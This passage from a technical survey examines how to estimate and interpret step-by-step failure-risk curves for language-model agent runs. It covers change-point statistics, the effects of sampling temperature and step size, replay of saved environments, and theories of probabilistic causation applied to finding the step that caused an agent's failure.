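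*Multiscale Change-point Segmentation* (Li, Guo and Munk, 2017) gives a similar result for a straight line from 0 to 1 with noise of variance 1. With 6m³ measurements, the most accurate staircase has m levels, which means 10 levels for 6,000 measurements and 20 for 48,000. This holds even if the analyst knows the best positions for the jumps in advance.

Climate researchers face the same problem. Shi and colleagues warn that a model of sudden shifts can turn a long warming trend into a series of steps. They analysed temperatures in central England from 1659 to 2020 and preferred a model with sloping segments, in which warming sped up in the late 1980s. They note that slightly different assumptions can produce different change points.

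Li and colleagues prove that when a fitted staircase rises by enough, we can conclude, at a confidence level chosen in advance, that the true curve also rose, but that rise may be gradual. They call a change point significant if the average level just before it differs from the average just after it. With their default setting, each average would cover four steps of a 75-step run, so a steep slope could pass the test. In many other applications, researchers can take measurements closer together until only a true jump would pass, but an agent run has no prefixes to measure between one step and the next.

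Allowing segments to slope solves only part of the problem. The model that Bigelow and colleagues used can fit a straight slope without a change point, but it counts a change in slope as a change point, so a curve that stays level and then starts to climb needs at least one. Strong evidence for at least one change point is therefore not necessarily evidence of a jump.

Their method also found false change points in nearly flat curves, because the software rescaled each series before fitting it and so magnified tiny fluctuations. Bigelow and colleagues reduced these false alarms by adjusting a noise setting by hand and adding random noise with a variance of 0.03. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, about the same as the sampling error from eight continuations, so the fix may have hidden some small changes.

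### How precisely a change can be located

Even when a change is real, its position may be uncertain. For a single jump between two level stretches, *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) shows that the smallest achievable error, in steps, is roughly the noise variance divided by the square of the jump. With eight continuations per step and a risk near 0.50, the noise variance is 0.031. The error is then about an eighth of a step for a jump of 0.50, so the method will usually find the right step. It is about 2 steps for a jump of 0.12 and about 15 steps for a jump of 0.045. These figures leave out constant factors, so only their relative sizes are meaningful. No method can reliably locate jumps that are too small or too close together for the amount of noise.

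A change in slope is harder to locate. Chen, in *Jump or Kink*, compares how fast the error shrinks as the number of measurements along a curve, n, increases:

| Type of change | Error shrinks in proportion to | With 100 times as many measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1/n | 100 times smaller |
| Change of slope, type known in advance | 1/n^(1/2) | 10 times smaller |
| Change of slope, type not known in advance | 1/n^(1/3) | 4.6 times smaller |

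Chen explains the rates by comparing two curves, one of which changes a small distance d later than the other. If the change is a jump, the curves differ by a fixed amount over a stretch of length d, so their total squared difference is proportional to d. If it is a change of slope, and the curves cannot jump, they differ by about d over much of their length, so the total is proportional to d². If the analyst must also consider curves with a small jump, two curves can differ by about d over a stretch of only length d, so the total is proportional to d³. Noise hides any total smaller than about 1/n, which leads to the three rates.

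A researcher who doesn't know whether a risk curve contains a jump or a slope is in the last and worst of these positions. *Detecting changes in slope with an L₀ penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) presents an algorithm for finding the best curve made of connected straight lines. Such a curve represents a slope properly, but its lines must connect, so it can only represent a jump as a very steep slope.

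### How well the estimators work

Before they measured any real runs, Shen and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 artificial curves with known shapes. When the true jump was at least 0.40, the method located it to within one step in 94 percent of cases. Only one of the 47 real curves from their main agent had a jump that large.

To see how the method performs on realistic curves, they treated the fitted version of each real curve as the truth and simulated measuring it 20 times. The full schedule, without the extra continuations they had used to check language models' labels, took 276 continuations per curve:

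| | Exact step found | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| All curves | 28% | 47% |
| Cliffs | 39% | 53% |
| Erosions | 22% | 44% |

Cliffs are easier to locate than erosions, even though many of the measured cliffs were small, because an erosion has several rises of similar size, which makes the largest hard to identify. Leaving out the stage that adds continuations around the largest rise reduced the number of continuations to 147 but also lowered the share of exact answers to 16 percent. The statistics in the study's previous section that depend on the exact decisive step, such as what the agent was doing at that step, are therefore less certain than those that depend only on its approximate position.

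Noise also distorts the concentration measure C, the largest rise divided by the sum of all rises. Suppose the risk stays at 0.50 for 13 measured points and then jumps to 1.00, so the true C is 1. With eight continuations per point, chance adds an average apparent rise of 0.10 between each pair of neighbouring points. The 12 pairs before the jump add 1.2 to the sum, which lowers C to about 0.5/1.7, or 0.3, well below the threshold for a cliff.

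This effect was so strong that the raw estimates gave the right shape for only 49 percent of the artificial curves. Shen and colleagues raised this to 92 percent with a *monotone fit*, which finds the closest curve that never falls. This usually helps because most apparent falls are noise. If three equally precise estimates are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.30, for example, the fit replaces the last two with their average, 0.45.

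But the fit also removes real falls in risk. In a run on the Requests library, 23 of 24 continuations from step 5 failed, but only four of eight from step 10 did. This was one of the two clear recoveries in the study, but the fitted curve stays flat at a risk of about 0.71 across both steps. The run counts as a cliff, with a C of 0.65, although the agent had apparently come close to failure and recovered before its largest rise in risk.

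The shape label is also meaningless if the risk never rose. Among flat artificial curves, the formula labelled 71 percent as cliffs, although the method detected a clear change in only 3 percent. Researchers should therefore confirm that the risk rose before describing the shape of the rise, especially for runs in which failure was almost certain from the start.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues used PELT, a change-point detection method, to divide a response into segments. They then smoothed the answer counts within each segment by averaging neighbouring positions, giving closer ones more weight. They chose PELT's penalty and the amount of smoothing by testing how well each setting predicted held-out continuations. When they resampled one model at every token, five continuations per position with smoothing were about as accurate as 110 without it.

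Most of that gain came from the long level stretches. Smoothing still improved the estimates near forks of at least 0.10, but it made no clear difference near forks of at least 0.15 and was slightly worse than the raw counts near forks of at least 0.20. Large forks are already visible in the raw counts, and a segment boundary that is off by even one token mixes answers from both sides of the fork.

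The method needed both segments and smoothing within them, because smoothing alone blurred sharp forks into slopes and segments alone turned gradual drift into steps. It also overstated the certainty of its estimates. On the questions used to develop it, its 90 percent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 percent of the time, so a researcher who used them to decide whether a change was real would be wrong too often.

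### Rare harm

When the risk is near 0.50, eight continuations usually include both good and bad endings, but harm may be much rarer. If the risk at a prefix is R, the chance that K continuations all end without harm is (1 − R)^K. With 32 continuations, this chance is still 5 percent when R is 0.089, so 32 harmless continuations are compatible with a risk of nearly 9 percent.

If an agent deletes a database in one run out of a thousand, a prefix could be almost 90 times as dangerous as the start of the run and still appear safe. It takes 299 continuations without harm to show that the risk is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. Detecting a rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent takes about 1,100 continuations on each side of the comparison.

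The early part of a harm curve would therefore look flat at zero even if the risk had increased tenfold. That increase hardly affects whether the curve is a cliff or an erosion, because it is a tiny part of the total rise, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know when the danger began. A few dozen continuations would easily detect a later jump from 1 percent to 50 percent.

### What a researcher can estimate reliably

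Shen and colleagues recommend the point of no return as a more dependable measure than the decisive step. Their test requires 24 continuations from a prefix without a success, which puts the chance of success from that prefix below about 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. They found a prefix that passed this test in each of the 47 runs. On the artificial curves, they found one whenever failure became certain and never when the curve was flat.

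Passing the test shows that success was unlikely from that prefix, but it may become likely later in the run. In one Sphinx run, Shen and colleagues placed the point of no return at step 76, but four of eight continuations from step 94 succeeded, as did all eight from step 96. An agent with a small chance of success will occasionally recover, so confirming a point of no return requires checking later prefixes too.

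A researcher can also measure the rise across several steps. On the even slope that adds 0.045 per step, detecting the rise at one step takes about 1,900 continuations per side, but detecting the rise of 0.45 across ten steps takes only 16. Shen and colleagues suggest judging a proposed step by the share of the total rise that falls within a few steps of it. Choosing the right range of steps is still difficult. In their simulated repeats, the ten steps on either side of the estimated decisive step contained, on average, only 44 percent of the drop in the chance of success. *Fast and Optimal Inference for Change Points in Piecewise Polynomials via Differencing* (2023) describes a more cautious method that returns intervals that each contain a change point, with widths close to the narrowest possible.

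Measuring risk at every tenth prefix can be enough to rule out a cliff. If no interval between measurements contains half of the total rise, no single step does either, unless risk also fell within that step's interval. Showing that a curve is a cliff requires finer measurement, because a rise across ten steps could be a jump or a slope.

The prefix in the middle of the window can help distinguish a jump from a slope. Suppose the risk rises from 0.25 to 0.75 over four steps. On an even slope, it is 0.50 after two steps, whereas with a single jump it is still 0.25 or already 0.75. About 30 continuations from the middle prefix are enough to tell these cases apart 80 percent of the time. If the risk rises only from 0.40 to 0.60, the same test takes about 210 continuations.

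## How far does the shape depend on how it is measured?

Even with enough continuations to remove the noise, the shape measured from a failed run can depend on how much of the run counts as one step, how random the agent's choices are (the temperature), how many steps each continuation gets, and how closely the restored environment must match the original. A long enough step turns any gradual rise into a jump, and a low enough temperature can do nearly the same. The evidence for these effects comes from failed coding tasks, test questions and a scripted simulation. Nobody appears to have tested them on runs that ended in harm.

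### Longer steps make jumps

A coarse risk curve has only some of the points of a fine one. Suppose a researcher measures curve B from the database example only at the start, after step 4 and at the end. The risks are 0.10, 0.56 and 1.00, so the rises are 0.46 and 0.44. The concentration C is then 0.46/0.90, or about 0.51, which makes the curve a cliff instead of an erosion.

| Steps per block | Points measured | C on curve A | C on curve B |
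|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a single block, C is always 1. With two blocks, one must contain at least half of the rise, so every run counts as a cliff. Curve A hardly changes until the last row because its jump happens at one step.

If the risk never falls, merging steps cannot lower C, because the total rise stays the same and the largest merged rise is at least as big as the largest single one. An erosion on a coarse curve is therefore still an erosion when the steps are split more finely, but a cliff on a coarse curve may no longer be one.

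This seems to have happened with real runs. Shen and colleagues first measured the risk every five or ten steps. For ten runs they published the shapes from this first pass alone, and nine were cliffs. They then measured more closely around the largest changes, and the final curves for the same ten runs show four cliffs. The final curves also used more continuations, so the spacing may not explain the whole difference.

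In 13 of the 47 runs, the largest rise in the final curve spans an interval of two to ten steps that the researchers could not narrow down. Four of these runs are among the 17 cliffs, including one with a C of 1.00 whose rise came somewhere between steps 15 and 20. Finer measurement could show that some of those four are erosions, but it could change an erosion to a cliff only if it uncovered falls in risk.

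Widely spaced measurements are less of a problem if the researcher then takes more measurements around the largest change. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, a schedule that started with sparser points found the exact decisive step as often as the full schedule did, using 230 continuations instead of 276.

### Tokens, sentences and tool calls

For an agent, a step is usually a large unit, made up of one tool call, the reasoning before it and the result after it. The 95 agent runs analysed in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) contained 1,276 decisions, about 154,000 sentences of reasoning and 2.4 million tokens. That averages about 120 sentences per decision and 15 tokens per sentence. If each sentence in an average decision raised the risk by 0.005, a curve measured only between decisions would show a jump of 0.60.

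The token is the smallest unit of the agent's choice, because the software makes one random draw per token. But most tokens are unlikely to be turning points. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model's uncertainty can be high between two tokens that mean nearly the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". *ReSET* (2026) argues that the uncertainty that matters varies between whole reasoning steps, not between single tokens.

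Measuring at every token is also expensive, so Bigelow and colleagues tested in *Forking Fast* what happens when researchers skip some. They compared cheaper curves with a reference that used 200 continuations at every token. The error is the distance between the two distributions of answers, measured in the same way as the size of a fork. Within ten tokens of a fork, with 30 continuations at each measured position, it grew as follows:

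| Tokens between measured positions | Average error near forks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.094 |
| 16 | 0.159 |
| 32 to 64 | about 0.16 |

The error near forks stops growing because measurements at that spacing have effectively missed the fork. The error grew more slowly away from forks. For the same total compute, unsmoothed curves were more accurate overall when the measured positions were further apart, so a researcher who chooses the spacing by overall accuracy may pick one that misses the forks. An average sentence is about as long as the 16-token spacing, so measuring sentence by sentence can show that the answer changed, but not which word changed it.

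The shape between two measured points depends on how the researcher fills the gap. Bigelow and colleagues joined the unsmoothed points with straight lines, which makes a fork between them look like a slope. Shen and colleagues counted the whole change between two points as one rise, so even a gradual change appears as a jump.

The unit used to measure progress also determines where in the run a rise appears. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measures a coding agent's progress in transcript tokens instead of tool calls. Reading one long file is a single call but can take up a large part of the transcript, so a rise that comes early on one scale may come late on the other. Changing the unit does not change C if the measurements are taken at the same points in the run.

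At each point, the same study includes only the runs that are still active. This makes sense for a monitor that has to decide whether to stop a run, but an average risk calculated this way can rise even when no run has become riskier. If half the runs have a risk of 0.20 and the other half 0.60, the average rises from 0.40 to 0.60 once the lower-risk runs finish.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1 (*Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*, 2023). With two options at 0.80 and 0.20, a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 gives 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. *On Applications of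 Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says temperature changes how the software explores the model's options, not what the model has learned.

Changing the sampling temperature changes the agent's policy and therefore its risk curves. Suppose that at temperature 1 an agent misreads a file with probability 0.20 and, if it does, overlooks the resulting error message with probability 0.60. The task fails if the agent makes both mistakes and succeeds otherwise. For simplicity, each choice is a single token.

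| Temperature | Risk at the start | Risk after misreading the file | Rise from misreading | Rise from overlooking the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The agent makes the same two mistakes in every row, but the decisive step is the misreading at the two lower temperatures and the overlooked message at temperature 2.

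As the temperature approaches 0, the agent's remaining choices become nearly certain. If the environment is predictable too, the risk at almost every prefix is close to 0 or 1, and any change from one to the other must be a jump. An agent that runs at exactly temperature 0 always follows the same path, so its curve is flat.

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) shows that methods that redraw a step can measure zero effect for a step that carries out the decision. In a simple simulated agent, Mahale made one step follow automatically from an earlier one. Redrawing the later step returned the same action every time, so its measured effect was exactly zero. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting how often redrawing a step produced a different action.

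No published experiment appears to have measured an agent's risk curve at more than one temperature. Shen and colleagues used 0.70 throughout, and drew only from the likeliest tokens that together made up 80 percent of the probability (a setting called top-p). Other experiments with agents compare only how often whole runs succeed:

- *Devstral* (2025) tested a coding agent at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. It solved about 43 percent of tasks on the first attempt at each setting, but the benefit of further attempts varied.
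- *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two models between 0.55 and 1.15. One was less sensitive to temperature than the other, possibly because its top-p and similar settings already excluded unlikely tokens.
- In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), a planner for physical tasks succeeded 52.6 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 60.0 percent at 1.25, and did much worse from 1.75. The planner chose among several candidate actions, so the result does not isolate the effect of temperature.

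If the average success rate stays the same but the gain from repeated attempts changes, as in the *Devstral* result, the success rates of individual tasks must have changed. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) accordingly treats each question's chance of success as a separate function of temperature. Researchers who select tasks of medium difficulty, as Shen and colleagues did, could therefore select different tasks at a different temperature, and the risk curve for each task could also change.

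Temperature may also matter mostly at a few points. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) set the temperature separately for the most uncertain fifth of tokens in mathematical reasoning and for the rest, and found that the uncertain tokens benefited from a higher temperature. Repeating this with an agent and measuring the risk curve at each setting would show whether a cliff depends on one uncertain choice.

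### When the original run follows a different rule

Bigelow and colleagues produced each original response by *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token, and then sampled the continuations at temperature 1. These are different policies, so the average change in risk along the original response no longer has to be zero.

Suppose an agent has two options at every step. The more likely one, with probability 0.60, raises the risk by 0.02, and the other lowers it by 0.03. Runs that sample between them stay at the starting risk of 0.10 on average, because 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.40 × 0.03. But a greedy run always takes the more likely option, so its risk climbs from 0.10 to 0.50 in 20 steps, in a pattern that looks like gradual accumulation.

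A greedy response, which uses the most likely word at every step, is also unusual. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose most likely word always has a probability of 0.45. Sampling from that model would pick the most likely word at ten steps in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts.

In two of Bigelow and colleagues' published examples, including the question about the actress, the correct answer was the most likely one at the start but disappeared along the greedy path. A sampled response can also lose the correct answer, but the probability of that answer, averaged over sampled responses, would stay the same.

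The forks are still real, because the researchers sampled the continuations after "Mia" and after "Robin" in the same way. But forks could be more or less frequent in ordinary sampled responses, and the curve could drift differently between them. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same settings for the original runs and the continuations.

### Running out of steps

If a repair takes at least 20 steps and the limit is 100, an agent that has not started the repair by the end of step 81 is certain to fail, even if all of its steps so far were sensible.

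To see how much the step limit affects the curves, Shen and colleagues repeated the first pass on ten runs with a full 100 steps from every prefix, instead of only the steps the run had left. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs. In the other four, it moved 15 to 54 steps later. In two of those, it moved to the last step, which suggests that the agent still had a fair chance of finishing when its steps ran out.

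The shape was the same under both budgets in eight of the ten runs. This is weak evidence that the shape doesn't depend on the budget, because with nine cliffs under each budget, at least eight runs had to match. The comparison also used the coarse curves that made most runs look like cliffs.

In runs that had originally reached the step limit, 62 percent of continuations ran out of steps, compared with 6 percent in runs where the agent had submitted its work. The published curves include 5 cliffs among the 18 runs that reached the limit and 12 among the other 29. A shrinking budget might spread the rise over more steps, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

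For harm, the effect can be the opposite. An agent with three steps left has fewer chances to delete a database than one with fifty, so its risk may fall towards the end of a run even if its judgement doesn't improve.

### Restoring the environment

Researchers often check that an environment was restored correctly by comparing *hashes*, short codes computed from the saved data that change if the data change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that identical hashes are not enough to confirm a correct restoration.

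In one experiment, researchers used a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random. A fixed script that knew the correct answers replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original run. The hashes matched every time, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20 percent failed.

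The saved data left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers, which a computer generates in a fixed order from a starting value, or *seed*. The live run had already used some of these numbers, but the restored copies started again from the beginning and so had different tool failures. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, the differences disappeared in all 24 states.

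None of this changed the final grade, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. Whether it would change the outcome for a real agent is unknown.

To estimate a risk curve, the continuations need independent tool failures at the right rate, but these need not match the failures in the original run. The greater danger is that all the continuations share the same failures. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the next call fails and ruins the task. If eight continuations use the same random numbers, either all of them fail at that call or none do. The estimated risk could then jump to 1 at one prefix and drop back at the next, with no change in the true risk. Five restored copies in the experiment agreed with one another in all 24 states, so comparing copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem.

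Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that studies publish a *replay certificate*, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run that nobody has altered. The reference can be the live run or one rebuilt by repeating its recorded actions. Researchers set the required level of agreement in advance and choose between two kinds of certificate:

- An *exact* (pathwise) certificate shows that a restored run reproduces the reference action for action when both use the same random numbers. Researchers need it to say what would have happened in this particular run if one action had been different.
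- A *distributional* certificate shows that restored and reference runs produce the same mix of results, within a stated margin. This is the kind a risk curve needs.

They also recommend checking that the comparison can detect a mismatch. Their hashes detected all 45 small changes they deliberately made to the saved data, but could not detect the missing random stream because it was never in that data. In a second environment, their first attempt to restore the database files had no effect because the program kept using a copy in memory, and no error appeared.

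Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of four comparable responses matched. Mahale cites an experiment in which 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Mahale's rule is to measure how much results vary when nothing is changed, and to report no effect smaller than that.

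Shen and colleagues' step-by-step replay check is stricter than a hash of the saved data, but only their restarts from step 0 tested whether the outcomes matched. The check also affected which runs they could study, because replay worked for 18 of the 20 selected runs that had reached the step limit but only 29 of the other 44. The published curves therefore over-represent runs that reached the limit.

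### What survives, and what to report

Changing the temperature can change any feature of a curve. For a fixed policy and budget, the true risk at a given prefix does not depend on how many other prefixes the researcher measures, but labels based on differences between prefixes can. In the main coding experiment, the 30 erosion labels are less sensitive to step size than the 17 cliff labels. Even so, the erosions are gradual only when measured by tool call, and any one of their rises may include a jump at a single sentence.

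A study can avoid depending on one step size by reporting how much of the total rise fits into the steepest stretch of one step, two steps, and so on:

| Length of the steepest stretch | Share of total rise, curve A | Share of total rise, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 78% | 13% |
| 2 steps | 83% | 27% |
| 4 steps | 94% | 53% |
| 8 steps | 100% | 100% |

Curve B's share grows roughly in proportion to the length of the stretch, as expected for an even slope, but the first row already includes most of curve A's rise.

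The study should also report the unit and spacing of the measurements, the temperature and top-p for both the original run and the continuations, and how many steps each continuation had. It should repeat some curves with the full step budget, using measurements fine enough to tell the shapes apart. It should include a distributional replay certificate from the middle of runs, and say how many runs failed the replay check and how they differed from the rest.

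## Is "the step that caused the harm" well defined for an agent that acts at random?

A perfectly measured risk curve still doesn't settle which step caused the outcome. Researchers usually define the cause as the step whose correction would have changed the outcome, but an agent that acts at random might fail or succeed after the same correction. The definition therefore gives an answer only once someone has chosen what replaces the step and how likely a good ending must then be. In the database example, most reasonable choices lead to step 4 on curve A, but to steps ranging from the first to the last on curve B. Most of these definitions come from research on failed tasks, but the same reasoning applies to harm.

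### The usual definition

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as "the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make execution succeed". The definition comes from Zhang and colleagues, who correct the later actions as well before asking whether the run would succeed.

The definition works well when little is left to chance. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared on both of two rankings. At step 16, one agent overlooked a film in the table it had been using, so the final answer was five instead of six. If the agent had compared the rankings correctly, almost any continuation would have led to the answer six.

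Deng and colleagues apply a slightly different test from the original one. A language model makes their final choice by considering whether the run would succeed if it continued from the corrected state, without also correcting the later actions. If several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each explains the failure. In both studies, the person or model choosing the step reads the transcript and imagines the corrected run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise this practice, arguing that a claim about what caused a failure needs evidence from an intervention that was actually run.

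### What replaces the step

Executing the correction once would not be enough, because the same correction can lead to different endings. If a replacement action a′ takes the place of step t, the result is a probability:

Pr(bad outcome | h_{t−1}, a′).

Its value depends on the replacement. On curve A, the agent draws its false conclusion at step 4 one time in ten, and the risk is about 0.02 when it doesn't. For curve B, suppose the agent draws the false conclusion half the time, which would make the risk 0.32 when it doesn't.

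| What happens at step 4 | Risk on curve A | Risk on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent draws the false conclusion, as it did | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| The researcher redraws the step from the same policy | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| The agent reaches the correct conclusion and continues | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| The agent reaches the correct conclusion and makes no later mistake | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the later actions as well removes the randomness, but the outcome then no longer depends on what the agent would have done. It shows only that the task could still be completed from that point, which is true at every point in the run until the database is gone.

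A fresh draw doesn't require anyone to decide which action is correct, but it makes "earliest" useless for choosing among steps. Redrawing step 1 restarts the run, which gives a 90 percent chance of a good ending on both curves, so step 1 would qualify whatever the agent did later. The usual definition avoids this only because it is limited to steps that someone has already judged to be mistakes, so the result depends heavily on that judgement.

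Choosing the latest qualifying step avoids this problem, but the choice can then depend on the required chance of success. On curve A, step 4 is the last step whose redraw gives at least an even chance of a good ending, and it remains the answer for any requirement above 20 percent and up to 90 percent. On curve B, the answer is step 1 for a requirement of 90 percent, step 4 for 50 percent, step 6 for 30 percent and step 8 for 10 percent.

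### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's software, released in June 2026, resamples each step of a run many times to find the commitment point, letting the agent continue to the end each time. It compares the share of these runs that end badly with the recorded outcome and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.

For a run that ended badly, the effect of redrawing step k is 1 − R_{k−1}, the chance of a good ending from the prefix just before that step. On curve A, the effects of the eight steps are 0.90, 0.90, 0.88, 0.90, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. By this measure, listing the disks at step 1 seems to matter as much as the false conclusion at step 4, because redrawing step 1 also redraws everything after it, and the agent usually avoids the false conclusion on its second attempt.

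Shah therefore chooses the last step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. In a simulated three-step run whose middle step decided the outcome, this rule selected the middle step, and redrawing the next step had no significant effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated the software on only two synthetic models. The three-step test is also easier than most real runs, where an agent usually still has some chance of a good outcome after its main mistake.

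That remaining chance makes the rule depend on the number of restarts. Shah calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the observed endings to see how much their average varies. With a common version of this method, the interval excludes zero only if at least four continuations end well. If the counts match their expected values, the rule gives these steps:

| Restarts per step | Curve A | Curve B |
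|---|---|---|
| 10 | step 4 | step 5 |
| 20 | step 5 | step 7 |
| 40 | step 7 | step 8 |
| 80 | step 8 | step 8 |

With enough restarts, the rule selects the deletion itself, even though the method was meant to find a cause before the step that executes the harm. A researcher could prevent this by requiring a minimum effect, such as 0.25. The answer would then stay at step 4 on curve A and step 6 on curve B, but it would depend on the chosen minimum.

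The same data also give the change in risk at a single step. On curve A, the rise in risk at step 4 is the effect of step 4 minus the effect of step 5, or 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

### Different rules on the same curves

Besides the decisive step, Shen and colleagues define an *onset*, the first step at which a one-sided statistical test at the 5 percent level detects a rise from the previous prefix. The table shows the results of applying these and other rules to the two curves. For rules that depend on sample size, it uses 200 continuations from each prefix.

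| Rule | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise | step 4 | steps 2 to 6 (tied) |
| First significant rise | step 4 | step 1 |
| Last measurable effect | step 8 | step 8 |
| Last effect of at least 0.25 | step 4 | step 6 |
| Point of no return (risk above 0.80) | step 5 | step 7 |

The entries for the first significant rise are the most likely results, but chance can produce others. With larger samples, the first significant rise appears earlier and the last measurable effect appears later. On curve A, a comparison with more than 3,000 continuations on each side would usually detect the rise of 0.02 at step 2, even though the risk falls back at step 3.

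In a real experiment, sampling noise would break the five-way tie on curve B, possibly in favour of a different step each time.

More data would not make these rules lead to the same step, because they measure different things. The first significant rise shows when the danger began to grow, and the largest rise shows when it grew the most in one step. The last effect shows how long the agent could still have avoided the outcome by acting differently, and the point of no return shows when avoiding it became unlikely. If the risk rises sharply enough, all four occur at nearly the same time.

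### Causes that raise the probability of their effects

Philosophers have long tried to explain how one event can cause another without guaranteeing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), the central idea is that a cause changes the probability of its effect, normally by raising it. Smoking causes lung cancer because it makes cancer more likely, even though many smokers never develop it. Salmon's *Probabilistic Causality* examines three early theories of this kind, by Hans Reichenbach, I. J. Good and Patrick Suppes, and finds serious flaws in each.

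*Postscripts to "Causation"* (Lewis, 1986) proposes a version for single events. Suppose that event c happens, event e then has some chance of happening, and e does happen. If that chance would have been much smaller without c, then c is a cause of e, even if the chance was low with c. For example, someone who connects a bomb to a randomiser causes the explosion if the bomb goes off, even if the randomiser gave it only a low chance of going off, because an explosion would have been far less likely without the connection. Similarly, an agent's step can cause a deletion that was still unlikely just after the step.

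Lewis uses "much smaller" to mean smaller by a large factor. If the probability of the effect would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent without the cause, that counts as much as a fall from 100 percent to 10 percent. By this standard, a step that raises the risk of deletion from 0.1 percent to 1 percent can be a cause, although a search for the largest rise in percentage points would miss it.

On curve B, risk grows by the largest factor at step 1, where it doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, although each of steps 2 to 6 adds more in absolute terms. Lewis's comparison would give larger factors than the curve does, because he compares the chance after an event with the chance without it. The curve compares the risk after a step with the risk before it, which is an average over everything the agent might do next, including what it did. On curve A, the false conclusion raises the risk by a factor of 8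 compared with that average, but by a factor of about 36 compared with the other conclusions the agent could have drawn.

### Causes that lower the probability of their effects

Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* discusses a version of the standard counterexample in which a golfer slices the ball badly, but it bounces off a tree and into the cup. The slice caused the hole-in-one even though it lowered the probability of one.

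In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Billy plans to throw a rock at a bottle only if Suzy does not, but has a 10 percent chance of departing from the plan. Billy hits 90 percent of the time and Suzy 50 percent. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she does, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545, where 0.95 is the chance that at least one rock hits when both throw. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and her rock breaks the bottle, so her throw caused the break even though it made a break less likely.

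Agents can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent is about to run a clean-up script that has an 80 percent chance of destroying a database. It decides to delete folders by hand instead, which lowers the risk to 30 percent, and then deletes the database by mistake. The change of plan lowered the risk, but this deletion would not have happened without it. Lewis handles such cases by following a chain of events. The change of plan made a manual mistake more likely, and that mistake made the deletion more likely, so the change is a cause of the deletion.

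An event can also raise the probability of an outcome without causing it. If Billy and Suzy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and only Suzy hits it, Billy's throw raised the chance of a break from 50 to 95 percent but did not break the bottle. Likewise, an agent might start two scripts that could each delete a database. If one crashes before the other deletes the database, risk would rise when the agent started the script that crashed and fall after the crash, so a rise in risk is not enough to identify a cause.

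Eells (1991), in *Token-level probabilistic causation*, offers an account of causation between particular events that uses the later movement as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* describes how Eells follows the probability of the effect from just before an event until the effect happens. A risk curve records something very similar. Eells distinguishes four relations between an outcome and an earlier event:

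| The outcome happened | How its probability moved | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| because of the event | rose and stayed higher | steps 4 to 8 | all eight steps |
| despite the event | fell, then rose later | step 3 | none |
| independently of the event | did not change, then rose later | step 1 | none |
| autonomously of the event | rose, then returned to its earlier level or below | step 2 | none |

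(Eells requires the later rise in the second and third rows to be gradual, so steps 1 and 3 on curve A fit only loosely.)

This account separates the steps that mattered from those that did not, but it does not narrow them down to a single step. On curve B, the deletion happened because of every step, which seems a fair description of erosion.

Eells's classification also depends on when we measure the probability. In the golf example, a hole-in-one becomes unlikely when the club strikes the ball at an odd angle. Once the ball is flying towards the tree, a hole-in-one is more likely than it was before the stroke, so Eells would say it happened because of the slice. The encyclopedia questions whether these are the most natural probabilities to assign. An agent's step raises a similar difficulty, since the risk may fall when the agent chooses a cautious command and rise when it reads a misleading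 result. No analysis of this kind of causation is generally accepted, and our intuitions about such cases may be inconsistent.

### What would this very run have done?

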